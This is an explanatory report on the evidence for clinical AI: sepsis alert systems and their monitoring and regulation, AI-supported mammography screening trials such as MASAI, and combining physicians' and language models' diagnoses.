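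Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) describes a two-year study of TREWS at five hospitals by Roy Adams and colleagues. The system monitored 590,736 patients, and the analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it had flagged before they received antibiotics. Clinicians who agreed with an alert had to confirm it, and the researchers compared patients whose alert was confirmed within three hours with the rest. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that, after adjustment for how the patients presented and how ill they were, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in the promptly confirmed group (confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%. If prompt confirmation caused the whole difference, it saved one life for every 30 patients whose alerts were promptly confirmed.

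However, the researchers did not randomise how quickly clinicians confirmed alerts. A doctor may quickly confirm an alert about a patient with a fever and an obvious chest infection but hesitate over one with vague symptoms, who might be more likely to die whatever the doctor does. A well-staffed ward may also answer alerts sooner and give better care overall. The researchers could adjust only for recorded differences. If clinicians instead responded fastest to the sickest patients, the study would understate the benefit of prompt confirmation.

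More fundamentally, TREWS had flagged every patient in both groups. The study compared prompt responses with slow or absent ones, so a hospital can't use it to estimate how many deaths to expect with and without TREWS.

The October 2026 commentary argues that working with clinicians from the start probably contributed to TREWS's better record, although the two systems also differ in their data, their definition of sepsis and the support hospitals gave them. The evidence for each also differs, because the Michigan study measured how well a model identifies sepsis, while the Johns Hopkins study measured what happened after clinicians agreed with one.

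### What randomised trials have found

Alerts sped up treatment in two randomised trials, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review from August 2026. The first trial included 598 emergency patients with sepsis at a single centre. For about half of them, the electronic record displayed a warning flag and the software notified a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alerts and 3.0 hours under standard care. Patients in the alert group spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 under standard care. The trial supports sending alerts to pharmacists as well as doctors, but it can't show how much of the benefit came from the pharmacist and how much from the flag.

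The second trial, at a Thai hospital, analysed 574 patients with sepsis. With a machine-learning alert, 68.4% received antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60.1% without it. The median time to antibiotics fell only from 50 to 46 minutes. An alert is less useful in a department that already treats most patients within an hour.

A much larger trial, with 60,055 patients in 45 wards at five Saudi hospitals, tested a fixed rule between 2019 and 2021 (Solomon, 2024, *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality*). The rule alerted a patient's nurse and doctor when the patient had any two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and altered consciousness. The hospitals trained staff in how to respond and expected them to acknowledge each alert, according to NEJM Journal Watch.

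The software ran on all the wards, but staff saw its alerts only once their ward's turn came, in random order. In-hospital mortality over 90 days was significantly lower when staff could see the alerts than when they could not. Wards never went back to hidden alerts, so more of the patients with visible alerts came late in the trial. The researchers therefore had to adjust for other changes over time, and the COVID-19 pandemic began midway through the trial.

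Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis screening decreases mortality* criticises the published article for not discussing whether the absolute benefit was large enough to matter. For example, a fall from 4 deaths per 100 patients to 3.6 is a relative reduction of 10% but an absolute reduction of only 0.4 percentage points. The article's conclusion also does not mention that the trial counted only deaths in hospital.

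Other evidence also favours alerts, but factors other than the alerts could more easily explain it. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death where emergency departments used alerts, with no significant difference in admissions to intensive care. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* describes a study in which sepsis mortality fell by 1.9 percentage points after emergency care nurses began receiving a deep-learning alert, but the study was not randomised.

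In a programme at Lausanne University Hospital, an algorithm called HERACLES classifies patients' data every six hours as confirmed, possible or invalidated sepsis, and dashboards built on the results show staff how good their care has been. Mortality among patients flagged by HERACLES fell during the 97,559 ward stays in the programme but not during 25,851 control stays, according to *An artificial intelligence-powered learning health system to improve sepsis detection*. Doctors in the programme also began to record sepsis more often. If they were investigating mild cases more often, and the algorithm then flagged more of them, mortality among flagged patients could fall even if no lives were saved.

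Sepsis alerts seem to get patients antibiotics sooner, and they probably prevent some deaths. However, the best randomised evidence that they prevent deaths comes from a three-item rule, and no trial of comparable size has tested a machine-learning predictor.

### Finding errors after launch

A hospital can start by running a sepsis predictor in silent mode, recording its scores on live patients without showing them to clinicians. The hospital can then count how many alerts staff would have received and see which cases the model would have missed, using records that the alerts haven't influenced. However, if the model works, some patients who could have had a warning during the silent period don't get one.

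Silent testing becomes harder once clinicians rely on alerts. In their 2026 study, Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions of the Epic model silently, but the hospitals depended on the model for care, so only the older version ran silently while the new one issued alerts.

Each hospital needs its own test because a threshold that suits one may fail at another. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to set the second version's threshold at 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta had to set it at 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many patients whom its own threshold caught. Kelly and colleagues cite a similar problem with a chest X-ray algorithm, which at a single threshold wrongly flagged none of the normal images in one dataset and 43% in another.

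A model that passes testing can still become less accurate over time. Mayo Clinic Platform gives the example of the COVID-19 pandemic, which changed the mix of patients that a sepsis algorithm had to assess. A hospital can plot the number of alerts each week to quickly spot a sudden change, such as a laboratory reporting a test in different units. Because that number can stay stable even when the model flags the wrong people, the hospital also needs to check how many alerts were right and how many cases the model missed, which takes longer.

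The right correction depends on what has changed. Suppose that only 10% of patients to whom a model gives a 20% risk now develop sepsis. The predicted odds are 1:4 and the actual odds are 1:9, so the hospital can correct the scores by multiplying all the predicted odds by 4/9. This lowers a predicted risk of 50% to 31%. It is the simplest form of recalibration and needs relatively few new cases.

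Recalibration doesn't change the order in which the model ranks patients. If the model ranked a patient with a harmless fever above one in early septic shock, it will still do so. To correct the ranking, someone has to retrain the model on new records and validate it again.

### When a successful alert looks false

Once a hospital uses sepsis alerts, its new records reflect how clinicians respond to them. Suppose a woman with a urinary infection has falling blood pressure, and the model flags her. A doctor responds with antibiotics and fluids, and her organs never fail. Her record then contains an alert but no sepsis, just as it would if she had never been in danger.

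Early treatment can make a sepsis model look much less accurate than it is. Suppose 100 patients will develop sepsis unless someone treats them early. The model flags 60 of them and 240 others who are in no danger, and early treatment prevents sepsis in 30 of the 60. The model was right in 60 of its 300 alerts, or 20%, but only 30, or 10%, look correct in the records. The records also contain 70 cases of sepsis, 30 of which the model flagged, so it appears to detect 43% of cases when it really identified 60%.

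If the hospital retrains the model on these records, it will learn that patients like the woman usually recover, and it will give the next such patient a lower score. If that score is too low to trigger an alert, she may be treated late. The records are more misleading for retraining when the original model worked well.

Alerts can also make a false alarm look correct. In the 2026 study, Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if the patient had organ dysfunction and clinicians had taken a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics. Suppose the model flags a man whose kidneys are failing for another reason, and the alert leads his doctor to order cultures and antibiotics just in case. He would then be counted as having sepsis. The researchers acknowledge that this could have inflated the model's accuracy. They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis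 after the new version was introduced, which is some reassurance, but the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version. They say the general problem has no standard solution.

One remedy is to withhold a small random share of alerts and track those patients under ordinary care. This gives the cleanest data, but some patients may die without a warning. At the five TREWS hospitals, withholding 5% of alerts would have affected about 340 of the 6,877 flagged patients with sepsis. If those patients had lost the full 3.3-point reduction in mortality, about 11 more would have died. The real figure would probably be lower, since clinicians don't confirm every alert promptly and the benefit may be smaller than it appears.

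A hospital could limit the harm by withholding alerts only for patients who score just above the threshold, since they are at the lowest risk of those flagged. It would then learn whether the threshold is in the right place, but nothing about patients with high scores. Introducing alerts ward by ward, as the Saudi hospitals did, provides comparison groups without alerts and takes them away from no one who already has them. These groups disappear once every ward has the system, so they can't be used to measure the drift that continues afterwards.

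Training only on records from before the launch avoids the distortion, but those records become more out of date each year. Doctors could instead review flagged patients and judge who was really in danger. That takes many hours of specialists' time, and the specialists will often disagree about someone who recovered after treatment. Statisticians could also try to estimate what would have happened without treatment. Such estimates need a record of why doctors treated some patients and not others, and if that record omits something important, they have the same weakness as the TREWS comparison.

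If a model seems to save lives, recalibrating its scores and checking samples of cases by hand are safer than routinely retraining it on the hospital's records. Recalibration still needs care, because treating patients makes the predicted risks look too high. When a model has drifted too far for recalibration, a small randomised comparison may be easier to justify than releasing a replacement that nobody can properly test.

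### American rules on changing an algorithm

In the United States, the rules for an update depend first on whether the software counts as a medical device. In 2016, Congress excluded decision support software from that definition if it meets four criteria. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that these include not analysing medical images and letting clinicians review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on them.

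The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, published its current interpretation of the law in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026). It replaced a 2022 version that critics said added conditions not in the law. The agency will ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), and for certain prediction software, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness*.

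The agency issued the revision without asking for public comment. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call this unusual for changes of this size and quote Commissioner Makary's aim to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The guidance describes the agency's thinking and is not legally binding.

Sepsis alerts do not clearly qualify for the exemption. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* points out that software for time-critical decisions can still come under FDA oversight. Hours matter in sepsis. A clinician can check the blood pressure and laboratory results behind a score, but cannot realistically work through hundreds of decision trees to see why they produced a score of 37.

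If the software is a device, the manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve future changes in advance. The agency's final guidance on such requests, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled* (2025), recommends that a plan contain three things:

- a description of the planned modifications
- the method for developing, validating and introducing them
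- an assessment of their impact.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the application to market the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes the plan covers without filing new applications. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that other modifications may still need a new application.

A plan for a sepsis predictor might allow the manufacturer to recalibrate the model every year, as long as it still catches at least 60% of cases and no more than 80% of its alerts are false. The plan would not cover using the model to predict heart attacks. The FDA reviews neither the original model nor its updates if the software is exempt, so hospitals have to rely on the manufacturer's testing and their own.

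Advance approval lets manufacturers correct drift sooner, which matters when patients or practice change faster than a regulator can review applications. But the plan works only if they validate each change on suitable data. If a manufacturer tests a retrained sepsis model only on records from hospitals that already use its alerts, the new version could meet every target in the plan and still miss patients whom the old version's alerts would have saved.

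## AI as a reader in breast cancer screening

Sepsis alerts change the records that researchers later use to evaluate them. This is less of a problem in breast screening, because a biopsy can establish whether a woman with a suspicious mammogram (an X-ray of the breasts) has cancer, and many of the cancers that screening misses are diagnosed later. Breast screening also had a systematic second check long before AI was introduced.

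### Two radiologists for each mammogram

European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine every screening mammogram. In Germany they work independently. If either finds something suspicious, both discuss the images with a head radiologist, and they recall the woman for further tests only if the suspicion remains. In the Swedish region of Skåne, the second radiologist can see the first one's opinion, so the two readings are less independent.

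In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. At that rate, the second radiologist reads about 2,300 mammograms to find one more cancer, which is a heavy workload for the many countries that are short of breast radiologists.

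Double reading still misses many cancers. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the German programme detected about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016. Most of the rest are interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds. They generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening, so their rate is a central measure of how well a programme works.

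Before the current generation of AI, computer-aided detection software marked suspicious spots on mammograms for radiologists to check. Lång and colleagues cite a study in which detection of in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, rose from 1.17 to 1.57 per 1,000 mammograms after clinics adopted the software. Detection of invasive cancers did not rise. The software also led to more false positives and higher costs, and researchers eventually concluded that its use in screening wasn't justified.

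### How the MASAI trial divided the reading

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested newer software, Transpara 1.7.0 from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, at four Swedish screening sites between April 2021 and December 2022. Its developers trained and tested the software on more than 200,000 examinations, including earlier mammograms on which radiologists had missed a visible cancer.

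In the AI group, the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two radiologists read those with a score of 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on examinations with scores of 8 to 10, but radiologists looked at the images without the marks first. The researchers instructed radiologists to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false positive. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

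Radiologists in the AI group always saw the score, and Lång and colleagues wanted it to influence them. They expected radiologists to recall fewer healthy women among those with low scores and to overlook fewer cancers among those with high scores.

The interim analysis shows how sharply the score separated the women:

| AI score | Women | Cancers found | Women screened per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
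| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

A further 306 women got no score because the software failed to process their images, and they had ordinary double reading.

A rough calculation shows why routing cases by risk can save so much work while missing few additional cancers. If a second reading finds 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women, it would find about 18 among the 40,000 women in the AI group. Only 15% of the cancers found in that group had scores below 10. If the same were true of the 18, dropping the second reading for women with scores below 10 would miss about three of them. But the cancers that one radiologist overlooks may be harder for the software to detect too. In earlier studies of the same version, only 45% of interval cancers had a score of 10. If the 18 resembled interval cancers, single reading would miss about 10 of them,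 and the software's scores and marks would have to help radiologists find at least 10 others to make up for the loss.

In the trial, radiologists found 244 cancers in the AI group and 203 in the control group, with a false positive rate of 1.5% in both. They made 44% fewer readings in the AI group (46,345 versus 83,231). The trial tested the score, the marks and the routing together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

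### Why a 12% reduction isn't the finding

The main question was whether screening with AI would miss more cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results for the 105,934 women randomised in the trial. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

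MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance. Because AI would save so much work, the researchers set the margin at 20% more interval cancers, a ratio of 1.20. The upper end of the confidence interval fell just below that limit, so screening with AI was non-inferior and required far less reading.

The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more, so the result does not establish that AI prevents them. The two rates amount to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it. If the methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large in about two trials out of five. Yet ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* states that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%, and The ASCO Post's *Randomized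 Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* makes a similar claim in its headline. *What MASAI reinforces about AI in USA screening mammography*, published by the manufacturer, ScreenPoint Medical, also claims a 12% reduction.

ScreenPoint Medical adds that there were 27% fewer aggressive cancers. The figure comes from comparing 43 interval cancers of the more aggressive types with 59. Gommers and colleagues report this difference without a statistical test.

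In the trial, sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it (p = 0.031). Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom radiologists cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

Sensitivity can rise even if interval cancers don't fall. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper. With AI, the interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000, so sensitivity was 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. If the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have been 78%. About two-thirds of the improvement comes from finding more cancers at screening, and sensitivity would have risen even if all the extra cancers were harmless.

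### A warning after a normal reading

Two radiologists still read every mammogram when AI was used in the German screening programme. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The software, Vara MG, tagged 57% of examinations as normal and applied a "safety net" to the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these examinations normal, the software showed the suspicious area and prompted a second look.

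The software showed this warning in 2,233 examinations, and radiologists changed their assessment in 1,077 of them. These changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or fewer than three recalls per cancer. Eisemann and colleagues say that these cancers would otherwise have gone undetected, though the other radiologist might have caught some of them. Nobody yet knows how many of the rejected warnings were also correct.

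Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), without recalling more women. These detection rates are adjusted; the unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0. The study was not randomised, and radiologists chose for each examination whether to use AI. Some used it to read the examinations tagged as normal and then switched to their usual software for the rest, which left more cancers in the control group. To correct for this, the researchers gave more weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI, and they found little remaining bias in a placebo analysis. The company updated the AI models three times during the study, so the results don't measure the performance of any single version.

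*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes GEMINI, a Scottish study in which AI software, Mia version 3, checked the mammograms of 10,889 women in 2023. Radiologists saw the AI's result only after double reading had cleared a woman, and only if the result favoured recall. The software flagged 1,345 such women. Staff reviewed their mammograms again, usually in under 30 seconds, and recalled 55 women, of whom 11 had cancer.

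For four of those 11 women, staff had already discussed the mammogram after the original double reading and decided against recall. Someone had probably already noticed the problem in these four cases, and the AI prompted a different decision.

### AI as one of the two readers

Using AI as one of the two readers saves more work. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and an AI each read the mammograms, and the radiologists didn't see the AI's results, so the researchers could compare two radiologists with one radiologist plus AI for the same women. Eisemann and colleagues report that one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers and recalled 4% fewer women than two radiologists. AI alone was on par with two radiologists, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading*.

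De Vries and colleagues simulated a more cautious version in Scotland. The AI replaced the second radiologist only when its result matched the first radiologist's decision not to recall a woman. In the simulation, this caught every cancer that routine double reading had found and reduced reading work by 37%. Adding the live check after double reading found the 11 extra cancers but reduced the work saved to between 19% and 31%, depending on how many people reviewed each flagged case.

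### Learning when to defer

In all these arrangements, someone chooses the thresholds. CoDoC, a system from Google and DeepMind, instead learns from past cases when to rely on the AI and when to leave the decision to clinicians. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022 preprint, published in a journal in 2023) explains how it works.

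For each past case, CoDoC needs the AI's confidence score, the clinicians' decision, and whether the woman turned out to have cancer. It uses these to estimate how often the AI and the clinicians were right at each score. For a new case, it uses only the AI's score. If clinicians did better at that score, they read the mammogram as usual, without the AI's opinion. If the AI did better, its decision stands and no radiologist reads the image.

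Suppose the AI would recall every woman with a certain score. Of 100 past cases with about that score, five had cancer and 95 didn't. Radiologists recalled four of the five and cleared 80 of the 95. Deferring to them would miss one cancer and spare 80 women a needless recall. The system defers if

λ × (change in sensitivity) + (1 − λ) × (change in specificity) > 0

The programme chooses λ, a number between 0 and 1, according to how much it values finding cancers compared with avoiding false positives. Few past cases involve cancer, which makes the counts at any single score erratic, so CoDoC smooths them across neighbouring scores.

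Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on past mammograms from 25,856 women in England. Compared with double reading, it would have found the same share of cancers while reducing recalls from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women and readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. The AI raised more false alarms than radiologists did for women over 70, and CoDoC deferred to radiologists more often for these women, even though age was not one of its inputs.

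Deferring to clinicians can't help if they are rarely right where the AI is wrong. The researchers also applied CoDoC to five commercial programs that look for tuberculosis on chest X-rays, and it improved three of them. For the other two, it gained almost nothing even when the researchers trained it on the test cases, which should have given the best possible result. A hospital could run the same analysis before paying clinicians to check an AI.

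The headline results of the different arrangements, compared with ordinary double reading, are:

| Arrangement | Cancers found | Recalls | Readings by radiologists | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One or two radiologists, depending on AI score (MASAI) | +20% | +5% | −44% | Randomised trial, interim analysis |
| Warning after a normal reading (Eisemann and colleagues) | +18% | −2.5% | No reduction | Live use, not randomised |
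| AI as one of two readers (ScreenTrustCAD) | +4% | −4% | One fewer per woman | Same women, paired comparison |
| AI as second reader for agreed negatives, plus a final check (de Vries and colleagues) | +10% | −1% | −19% to −31% | Part live, part simulated |
| Learned deferral (Dvijotham and colleagues) | About the same | −15% | −67% | Past data |

The percentages can't be used to rank the arrangements, because the software, the women and the radiologists differed. A programme that recalls many healthy women has more room to reduce recalls than one that already recalls few. The evidence for MASAI's arrangement is the strongest because it comes from a randomised trial with follow-up for interval cancers. CoDoC has the largest projected saving, but its figures are based on the assumption that radiologists would read just as well if they saw only the cases the AI left to them.

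### Cancers that both miss

Radiologists and AI often fail on the same cancers. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* examined 454 cancers that had developed in the second breast of Korean women already treated for breast cancer. Mammography readings by radiologists and by AI compared as follows:

| | AI found it | AI missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
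| Radiologists found it | 205 | 38 | 243 |
| Radiologists missed it | 66 | 145 | 211 |
| Total | 271 | 183 | 454 |

Of the 454 cancers, radiologists missed 211, the AI missed 183, and both missed 145. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed only about 85 (211 × 183 ÷ 454). The AI found 84% of the cancers that radiologists had found but only 31% of those they had missed. As a second check, it was therefore only about half as useful as its overall sensitivity of 60% suggests.

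These women had regular follow-up after cancer, often with ultrasound, which finds tumours that don't show up on a mammogram, so the exact figures may not apply to ordinary screening. But the pattern in screening is similar. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which the MASAI software gave its highest score to 87–90% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 45% of interval cancers. The radiologist may still decide not to recall a woman whose mammogram gets a high score.

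One reason for these shared errors is that many cancers are not visible on the mammogram. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. They found no abnormality in 82 cases (69%). Some of these tumours may not have existed yet or may have been too small to see. A better reader of the same images could most plausibly have helped the other 37 women, whose cancers were potentially missed.

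A different test is more promising than another reader for finding cancers that don't show up on a mammogram. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes a randomised trial for women whose mammograms radiologists had cleared but whose AI scores were in the top 6.9%. As in MASAI, a risk score determines who gets more attention, but here that means an MRI scan, which can reveal tumours that neither the radiologists nor the AI could have seen on the mammogram. The trial's main outcome is the number of advanced cancers over 27 months.

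### Are the extra cancers worth finding?

Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause symptoms. Finding one of these is called overdiagnosis, and it can lead to surgery the woman didn't need. The concern is greatest for ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, particularly when it is low-grade.

Radiologists seem to find more ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) when they use AI. In the German study, DCIS detection rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, which accounts for about 0.6 of the one extra cancer found per 1,000. Detection of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, which could be due to chance. In MASAI's interim analysis, radiologists found 60 in situ cancers with AI and 38 without it, so 22 of the 41 extra cancers were in situ.

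The European expert panel is more reassured by MASAI's later results, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. It regards this as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis, but cancers that would never have spread can have the same features as cancers found early. In Germany, detection of the least aggressive grade of invasive cancer rose from 0.9 to 1.2 per 1,000 women, while detection of the most aggressive grade fell from 0.8 to 0.6. The fall may partly reflect missing data, because the AI group had more invasive cancers with no recorded grade.

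MASAI's figures don't show how many of the extra cancers found with AI were harmless. AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. The remaining 1.2 must be a mixture of cancers that the next screening round would have caught and cancers that would never have come to light. If most would have been caught at the next round, radiologists should find fewer cancers in the AI group at that round, and the two groups' totals should converge. If most are harmless, the gap will persist. This comparison works only while the control group is screened without AI, because AI would otherwise find the same harmless cancers there.

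### What happens when a reader is removed

MASAI gives good evidence that one experienced radiologist with AI can replace two for most women. All but one of its 16 radiologists had more than two years of experience in breast imaging, and only those with that much experience could read alone. They worked at a single centre with one type of mammography machine. A programme with less experienced radiologists may not get the same result.

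Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the examinations tagged as normal. Reading work would have fallen by 57% and recalls by 15%, but screening would have missed 20 of the 1,679 cancers detected in the AI group. Radiologists had recalled 1,905 women to find those 20, or about 95 per cancer, compared with seven per cancer in the AI group as a whole. Many programmes might accept that trade-off, particularly if it gave radiologists more time for suspicious images.

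However, the tag may have made those 20 cancers harder to find. Radiologists using their ordinary software found 25 cancers in 107,164 examinations that the AI had classified as normal, nearly twice the rate in the AI group. Radiologists may have chosen different cases to read with the ordinary software, but they may also look less closely at examinations tagged normal. The AI group's median reading time was 16 seconds for these examinations and 30 seconds for those with neither a tag nor a warning.

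Routing also makes cancers rarer among the examinations that a radiologist reads alone. At scores of 1 to 7 in MASAI, a radiologist who reads 50 examinations an hour would go about 100 hours between cancers. Staying alert for something that rare is hard, and Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could come to over-rely on AI. De Vries and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations assume no change in how people read.

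Two radiologists also perform poorly at different times, whereas a fault in the AI can affect every mammogram at once. In Scotland, the software flagged 14.6% of women for recall, compared with 13.0% in an earlier study at the same site, possibly because an update had changed the mammography machines' images. The manufacturer had recommended recalibrating the AI, but the study team had neither the time nor the necessary approvals, so it paused further changes to the machines during the study instead.

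Programmes also need enough radiologists to cover the times when the AI is unavailable. In Scotland, a coding error kept the images of 4,992 women from reaching the software, and another 1,260 examinations fell outside its intended use. Every woman was still getting ordinary double reading, so none had fewer readings as a result. A programme that had already cut its staff would have had to delay those readings or rely on one radiologist without AI.

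Software updates bring a further risk, because the trial results apply only to the version that researchers tested. The MASAI team is storing the trial's mammograms to run updated algorithms on them and compare the results with the women's known outcomes. This can reveal whether a new version misses cancers that the old one caught, but not how radiologists will respond to the new version's scores and marks. Programmes will therefore still need to monitor recalls and interval cancers after each update.

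## Physicians and language models diagnosing the same patient

A radiologist reading a screening mammogram decides whether to recall the woman, so if two readers are both wrong, they have made the same mistake. A physician with a feverish, confused patient has to choose among thousands of diseases, so two diagnosticians can easily be wrong in different ways. This makes their opinions easier to combine, because a wrong answer gets little support if only one of them gives it.

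Researchers compare physicians using a language model with physicians working alone, and also with either the physician or the model alone, whichever is more accurate. They make the second comparison because a model can improve a physician's accuracy while the two together remain less accurate than the model alone. For example, a physician might be right in 75% of cases alone and 82% with the model, while the model alone is right in 87%.

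### Pooling separate opinions

The clearest success comes from a study in which physicians and models never saw each other's answers. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors submit and solve cases. Physicians, from residents to senior doctors, had entered 40,762 answers, each a single diagnosis or a ranked list. The researchers gave the same cases to five models from 2023 and early 2024 (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro 1.0, Llama 2 70B and Mistral Large) and asked each for its five most probable diagnoses.

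Software first converted every answer to a code in SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary, so that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" would count as the same diagnosis. Each diagnosis then scored one point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. The researchers weighted these points by how accurate each source had been on a separate set of cases, then added them up for each diagnosis.

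Suppose a patient has chest pain from a tear in the aorta. The physician lists an aortic tear first and a blood clot in the lung second. One model lists a heart attack first and an aortic tear second, and another lists pneumonia first and an aortic tear second. If all three lists count equally, the aortic tear scores 1 + ½ + ½ = 2 points, the heart attack and pneumonia score 1 each, and the clot scores ½. The correct diagnosis ranks first even though both models put a wrong disease first, because they chose different wrong diseases.

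Four of the five models did better than the average physician, and the five models pooled did better than 85% of physicians. Yet adding a single physician's list of diagnoses improved every model's results. Adding even the weakest model, which was less accurate than the average physician, generally helped physicians a little. Replacing one physician in a group with one of the two best models also made the group more accurate.

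Mixed groups did best because physicians and models tended to miss different cases. Depending on the model, the correct diagnosis was missing from its list in 34% to 54% of cases, and an individual physician had listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases. The models agreed with one another more than with physicians, especially when the models were wrong, so a physician could contribute a correct diagnosis that a group of five models had missed.

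The errors of physicians and the best model were still far from independent. Physicians missed the right diagnosis in 49% of cases and the model missed it in 34%. If these errors were independent, both would have missed it in about 17% of cases. The published figures imply that both missed it in about 24%, which is higher because some cases are hard for everyone.

Zöller and colleagues regard the improvement as an upper limit on what clinics could expect. Editors chose the cases partly for their educational value, which probably excluded many straightforward, everyday cases. A formula also combined the diagnoses, and no physician had to decide whether to believe the result.

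Pooling can also work without physicians. *RareLens* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combined the reasoning of several language models about patients with rare diseases. The system learned from past cases how to weigh the models' answers, which worked better than taking the average or the most common answer. Using only what a doctor would know at the first visit, it put the right diagnosis first in 65.5% of 8,567 cases, compared with 57.1% for GPT-5, the best single model. It also found the right diagnosis in 15% of the cases that at least ten models had got wrong, so a minority answer can be worth keeping if the system has learned when to give it weight.

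### Counting shared errors

Amoei and colleagues propose that each hospital run a paired audit before it adopts a model, to find out how many of its own clinicians' errors the model would catch. A hospital can't tell this from the model's accuracy. In the audit, clinicians record their diagnosis and plan for each case without seeing the model's answer. The hospital runs a fixed version of the model on the same information, and reviewers compare both answers with a reference standard agreed in advance.

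In their invented example, reviewers assess 1,000 cases. Only the clinician is wrong in 8.0% of them, only the model in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%:

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 | 905 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

The clinician is wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about seven of every 1,000 cases (9.5% × 7.5% = 0.71%). The audit found 15 per 1,000, which is 2.1 times as many.

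The model could still help a great deal, since it was right in 80 of the 95 cases that the clinician got wrong. When the two disagree, Amoei and colleagues recommend asking another clinician who hasn't seen either opinion. If this second clinician correctly settles 80% of the 140 cases that only the model or only the first clinician got wrong, 28 errors remain. Adding the 15 cases that both got wrong gives 43 errors, compared with 95 for the first clinician alone.

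The total could be lower still, because in some of the 15 shared errors the clinician and the model would name different wrong diseases, and those cases would also go to the extra clinician. For example, if a patient has a clot in the lung but the first clinician diagnoses pneumonia and the model diagnoses heart failure, their disagreement still prompts a review. Zöller and colleagues found that physicians and models put the same disease first less often when both were wrong than they did overall. The dangerous cases are those in which both name the same wrong disease, because their agreement looks like confirmation.

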